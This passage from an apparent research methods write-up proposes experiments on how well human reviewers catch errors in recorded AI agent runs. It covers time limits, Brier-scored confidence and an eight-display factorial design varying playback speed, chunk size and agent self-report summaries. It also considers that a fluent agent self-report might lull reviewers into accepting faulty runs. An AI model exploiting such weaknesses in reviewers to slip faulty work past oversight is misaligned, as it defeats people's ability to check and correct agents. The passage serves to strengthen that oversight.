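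Taking the browser away would solve this problem, but reviewers would then miss errors that become visible only when somebody checks an outside source. Researchers could instead provide a saved copy of the websites and record which pages people open. They shouldn't just exclude the people who redo the task. If a confusing display leads more people to do so, excluding them would leave an unrepresentative group for that display and could make it look better or worse than it is.

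A time limit also affects the comparison. Suppose reviewers need four minutes to find an error with one display and six with another. With a five-minute limit, the displays differ in accuracy, but without a limit they differ only in time. Both the HANSEL study and the last Magentic-UI study used a five-minute limit, though the Magentic-UI study let people continue after a reminder. Testing several limits, such as two, five and ten minutes, would show whether a display helps people find more errors or only find them sooner.

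Researchers should also report times for all tasks, not just the ones people got right. A display might look fast because people solved only the easy tasks with it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the choice made little difference, since HANSEL saved about 43 seconds on correctly answered tasks and about 45 seconds on all tasks.

### Confidence that means something

Mean confidence with HANSEL was 6.05 on a seven-point scale, but a rating like this can't show whether people who are right 82% of the time are overconfident. Asking people for the probability that their verdict is right is better, because researchers can then calculate the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

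Suppose a reviewer gets 14 of 20 verdicts right. If the reviewer was 90% sure each time, the Brier score is (14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50%. If the reviewer was 70% sure each time, it is 0.21. A display that raises confidence from 70% to 90% without improving the verdicts therefore makes the score worse.

Confidence is most useful when it is lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, because a team can then recheck the doubtful cases. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested as overseers differed greatly on this. One was 91% confident on average when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 76% when it wrongly rejected one. For another, the figures were 95% and 94%, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting wrong rejections. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their new display made people more confident about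 errors they had missed. Averaging confidence over all verdicts would partly hide this effect.

### An experiment with eight displays

A factorial experiment, which varies several settings independently, could separate the effects of speed, chunk size and summaries:

| Setting | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Playback speed | 1x | 4x |
| Chunk size | A pause after every step | A pause after every decision |
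| Summary | None | The agent's self-report, shown before the recording |

These settings combine into eight displays. Reviewers would watch each recording once and couldn't pause it themselves. The pauses would total the same length in both versions. On the museum run, they could last 5 seconds after each of the 12 steps or 12 seconds after each of the five decisions. Everyone would see the whole recording, so the summary would add text without removing any evidence.

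The study could use 16 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one sound run of the same task. In half of the pairs, the fault would be visible in a single step, like the click on Friday, while in the rest the reviewer would have to combine two steps to find it, as with the guessed youth price. Each reviewer would judge one run from every pair, eight faulty and eight sound, and see two runs in each of the eight displays. Different groups of reviewers would see the same run in different displays, so that every run appears in all eight.

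After each recording, reviewers would say whether the run was sound or faulty, how likely they were to be right, and where the first consequential error occurred. The explanations discussed so far predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Fast playback hides details | At 4x, reviewers catch fewer faults but raise no fewer false alarms, so d′ falls |
| Slower playback makes actions look worse | At 1x, reviewers flag more faulty and more sound runs, so c falls and d′ stays the same |
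| Small chunks draw attention to details | With a pause after every step, reviewers catch more single-step faults |
| Small chunks separate related steps | With a pause after every step, reviewers catch fewer faults that involve two steps |
| A fluent summary reassures people | With the self-report, reviewers accept more runs of both kinds and feel surer, even when they are wrong |
| A summary gives people something to check | With the self-report, reviewers catch more faults without more false alarms, so d′ rises |

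Several of these could be true at once. The two effects of small chunks might cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the experiment needs to include both kinds of fault.

Sixty-four reviewers would provide 1,024 judgements, or 512 at each speed. By the earlier calculation, that is roughly enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 82%. The same judgements also provide 512 for each chunk size and 512 each with and without the summary, so one experiment can test all three factors. Testing whether the effect of speed depends on chunk size would take about four times as many judgements, assuming the effect differs by the same seven points between chunk sizes. The researchers should choose their main comparisons in advance, because three independent tests at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

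If reviewers did better at 1x, the cause could still be either the slower speed or the longer total viewing time. To separate the two, another group could watch the 4x version four times. If they did as well as reviewers who watched once at 1x, total viewing time would matter more than the length of each viewing, and reviewers could replace one slow viewing with several fast ones.
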